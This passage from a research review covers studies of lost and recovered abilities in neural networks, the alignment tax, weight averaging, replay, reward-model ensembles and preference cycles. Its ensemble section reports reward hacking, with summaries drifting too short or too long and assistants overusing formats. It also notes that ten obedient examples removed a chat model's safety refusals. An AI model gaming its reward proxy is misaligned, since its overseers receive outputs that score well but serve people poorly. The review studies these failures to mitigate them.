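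These features still counted towards the metric, since the shape of a bird predicts the label even when the background does too. The Waterbirds and CelebA networks had also started from weights trained on ImageNet, which may have supplied many of the features. To test networks without this pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues used images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When both halves always matched the label in training, the networks scored 0% on their worst group once the halves disagreed. A new linear classifier could still identify the harder picture well if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but much less well if it was a car or a truck. A strong shortcut can therefore leave a difficult feature poorly represented, as Hermann and Lampinen had found with shapes and colours.

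Retraining the last layer may also work less well outside standard tests. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the group where the model performs worst but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Relearning compared with learning

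Recovery experiments on language models usually retrain all the layers, which can create a new feature as well as uncover an old one. If an ability returns after 100 steps of retraining, it may have survived, or it may be easy to learn. To tell which, researchers need to give the same retraining to a control model that never had the ability.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues included such controls in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023). They trained small transformers to count how often the letters *a*, *b* and *c* occurred in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, there was always exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. Jain and colleagues call a thin addition like this a "wrapper" around the old ability.

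Fine-tuned models tended to use this shortcut if *b* had been rare in the original training. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons made the models better at counting *a*s again, and a linear probe could still recover the number of *a*s from their activations. Probes did worse on some models fine-tuned at a higher learning rate, so fine-tuning did not always leave the old ability intact.

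Jain and colleagues then retrained the models to count *a*. The models did well within 1,000 steps if *b* had been common in the original training, but took about 3,000 if it had been rare. A control that had originally learned to count *b* took 4,500. The one-third saving in the rare case is much weaker evidence that the ability survived than the larger saving in the common case.

A second experiment used models that write short children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them in three ways to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control had not been trained on any stories with twists. The table gives the percentage of stories that a classifier judged to contain a twist, for models fine-tuned at the higher of two learning rates.

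| Fine-tuning method | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Filtering and "mix and match" | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| Control, trained without twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The fairest comparison is between the control and the model fine-tuned with randomisation, because both started at 12%. After 30 steps, the control had reached 31% and the fine-tuned model was 25 points ahead of it, which suggests that the fine-tuned model had kept something useful. Without the control, a researcher might have mistaken a 19-point rise for the revival of a lost ability. After 3,000 steps, the control was slightly ahead, so an ability's eventual return is no evidence that it survived.

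### Facts that the retraining data leave out

Training a large language model from scratch without one ability would be extremely expensive. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) avoided this expense in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* by inventing biographies for 200,000 people, with six facts about each, such as a birthday and a university. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 of these people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people.

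In the first 150 steps of that last stage, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained copies of it on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. Nobody can work out one invented person's birthday from another's, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. After retraining, copies saved during those 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and copies from the end of training scored 96%.

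The model had therefore kept nearly all the facts but stopped using them to answer questions. Zheng and colleagues call this *spurious forgetting*. They also found that the first 150 steps changed the weights along much the same directions as the original question training, which suggests that these steps mostly undid it.

Their evidence from existing chat models is less conclusive. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that taught it to be completely obedient, and its safety score on a set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning it on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%. But they had no control model without safety training, and ten refusals might be enough to teach almost any chat model to refuse. The test also included no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. These chat models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters,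 and larger models may forget differently.

### What success and failure establish

Recovery can succeed despite dimension loss, because a new last layer can amplify a shrunken direction if there is little noise. Recovery can show that a feature was not erased, but researchers have to measure the feature's variance to find out whether it shrank.

A failed recovery shows only that one kind of retraining did not work. For example, Kirichenko and colleagues studied networks that tend to recognise objects by texture instead of shape. When shape and texture conflicted, an ordinary ImageNet network classified images by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%. The ordinary network may have lacked good shape features or had them in a form that a linear layer could not use.

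Before concluding that a model has lost an ability, researchers should try the same retraining on an earlier copy that still has the ability but temporarily cannot use it, for instance because they have replaced its last layer. If retraining doesn't restore the ability in the earlier copy either, the method is at fault. If it restores the ability only in the earlier copy, the later copy has probably lost something. The evidence for erasure would be stronger if retraining all the later copy's layers took as long as training a model that never had the ability. Even then, traces too weak to speed up learning might remain.

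### Averaging old and new weights

Preventing a loss may be easier than reversing it. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied the *alignment tax*, the abilities language models lose when developers train them on human preferences. As they trained a 3-billion-parameter model, its reward rose while its translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse. Its accuracy on common-sense questions improved at first, then fell.

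They compared several remedies, including early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, and LoRA. Nearly all of them gave a worse trade-off between reward and retained abilities than simply averaging the model's weights from before and after training:

averaged weights = (1 − *α*) × weights before + *α* × weights after.

Averaging can restore a direction that nobody has identified. Suppose training shrinks an unmeasured direction in a linear layer from 1 to 0.1. If *α* is 0.2, the averaged value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the variance along the direction recovers from 0.01 to 0.67.

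The same formula keeps only a fifth of every useful change to the weights, yet the reward falls less than this would suggest. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because the old and new models rely on partly different features. Where the tasks are similar, the averaged model can use both sets, which are less likely to fail together than either is alone. As they predicted from this explanation, averaging only the lowest third of the layers improved both the reward and the other abilities.

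Lin and colleagues also tested a version with separate ratios for three groups of layers on Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model. The model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its reading comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9. Its common-sense accuracy hardly changed. They acknowledge that their method does not fully remove the tax.

Averaging requires a saved copy of the starting weights but no list of the abilities to protect, which helps when some of them are unmeasured. Choosing *α* still requires measurement. Lin and colleagues recommend 0.2 because it worked well on their tests of reading, common sense and translation. An ability outside those tests might need a different *α* without the developer knowing.

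### Replaying earlier data

*Replay* mixes examples from earlier training into the new training data. Zheng and colleagues compared it with other methods on the invented biographies.

| Method | Original people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Replaying examples that the model generated itself | 18.9% | 99.9% |
| Partly reversing the early weight changes | 22.6% | 99.4% |
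| Freezing the lowest seven layers and stopping early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replaying 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Replaying 50% of the old data | 80.6% | 99.9% |

Replay makes the old ability part of the proxy. In the earlier two-input example, even a small loss term that rewarded using the second input stopped weight decay from erasing that ability. Replay therefore protects an ability only if the developer has examples that use it. Examples written by the model itself were a poor substitute, because Zheng and colleagues removed more than 80% of them for being malformed, duplicated or inconsistent with real data.

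A general-purpose model has so many abilities that any practical sample of its original training text will miss many of them. Lin and colleagues replayed up to four times as much original text as there was preference data, but this was still only about 0.01% of the text the model first learned from. Averaging did better than replay on two of three benchmarks.

Freezing layers doesn't require old data, but it can hinder new learning. When Zheng and colleagues taught Llama-3-8B a series of new facts, ordinary training succeeded 62.5% of the time. Freezing the lowest layer after the first set of facts raised this to 70.9%, while freezing the lowest six throughout lowered it to 51.5%. Developers therefore have to measure both old and new abilities to decide how many layers to freeze.

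### Combining reward models

Developers can also try to improve the proxy. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

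Suppose all five reward models give a good answer 2 points. Four of them give a bad answer 1 point, and the fifth mistakenly gives it 9. Ranking by mean score favours the bad answer, 2.6 to 2. Both of the more cautious rules choose the good answer. Ranking by lowest score favours it 2 to 1. Subtracting half the variance from the mean leaves it at 2, because its scores don't vary, while the bad answer's variance of 10.24 brings it down to about −2.5.

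Coste and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, used a larger reward model as the gold standard. In best-of-*n* sampling, neither cautious rule led to over-optimisation, even with 12,500 answers to choose from, but the mean did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

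Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using preferences from real people. For each task and model size, they trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on two of the tasks, two reward models built on different language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Reward models built on the same language model were more likely to make the same mistakes.

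Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models built on different language models were more robust than ensembles built on a single one, and that both were better than one reward model. Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Summaries became too short when the researchers rewarded factual accuracy and too long when they rewarded general quality. Assistants trained to be helpful overused a few standard formats. All the reward models in an ensemble made similar errors, so they gave these answers similar scores.

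The two studies are compatible. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the gold model also labelled the training data, so a preference for long answers in those labels would have counted as correct. People's ratings may contain biases that every reward model learns, and adding more reward models does not correct these. In some ensembles, the models share even more of their parts to save compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that three final layers on one shared network achieved gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models, but this test also used a gold model. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other variants, including averaging the weights of several reward models.

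An ensemble can reduce errors in measuring what the raters judged, but it cannot add a quality that the ratings leave out. Developers need separate proxies for missing qualities. For example, rewarding summaries for completeness as well as accuracy might keep them from becoming too short, but developers would first have to notice that completeness was missing and find a way to measure it.

### What a single score cannot represent

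*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that keeping more detail in a reward model's internal representation can expose disagreements that no single score can represent. The extra detail therefore may not improve the model's judgements as much as developers might expect.

Suppose raters fall into three equal groups. The first ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the combined preferences form a cycle even though each rater is consistent.

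Reward models usually assume that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)), where *r* is an answer's reward. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with a probability of two thirds, then the preferred answer's reward in each pair would have to be higher by log 2, or about 0.69. These three differences add up to 2.08, but they must add up to zero, so no set of rewards can match all three probabilities.

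If most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of rewards can match all three preferences. This cycle disappears when the reward model's representation cannot distinguish A from C. Two thirds of raters prefer A to B but only one third prefer C to B, so A and C, treated as one answer, appear to tie with B, and equal rewards fit the comparisons perfectly. The fit is perfect only because the representation omits a difference that people care about.

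Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable loss is the sum of *embedding loss*, which comes from differences that the representation leaves out, and *agreement cost*, which comes from preferences that no single score can fit. In their example, a richer representation reduces the embedding loss from 0.038 to zero but raises the agreement cost from zero to 0.038, so the total stays the same.

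In experiments with artificial preferences and with ratings of jokes and sushi, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the representation gained dimensions. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. Extra detail need not make the reward worse, because if a richer representation keeps everything in the simpler one, the final layers could in principle ignore the additions and give the same scores. A higher total must therefore have another cause, such as imperfect fitting or a restriction on the rewards the model can use.

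Even preferences without cycles can produce a misleading reward. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters who pay only partial attention and otherwise fall back on a default. If they favour longer answers by default, for instance, a single reward may fit their choices exactly and still rank a long answer above one they would prefer on reflection.

A reward model can keep every dimension of its representation and still lose information when it reduces that representation to one number. Giving each group of raters its own score would preserve the disagreement between groups, but developers would have to know which raters belong together and decide how much weight to give each group when the scores conflict.
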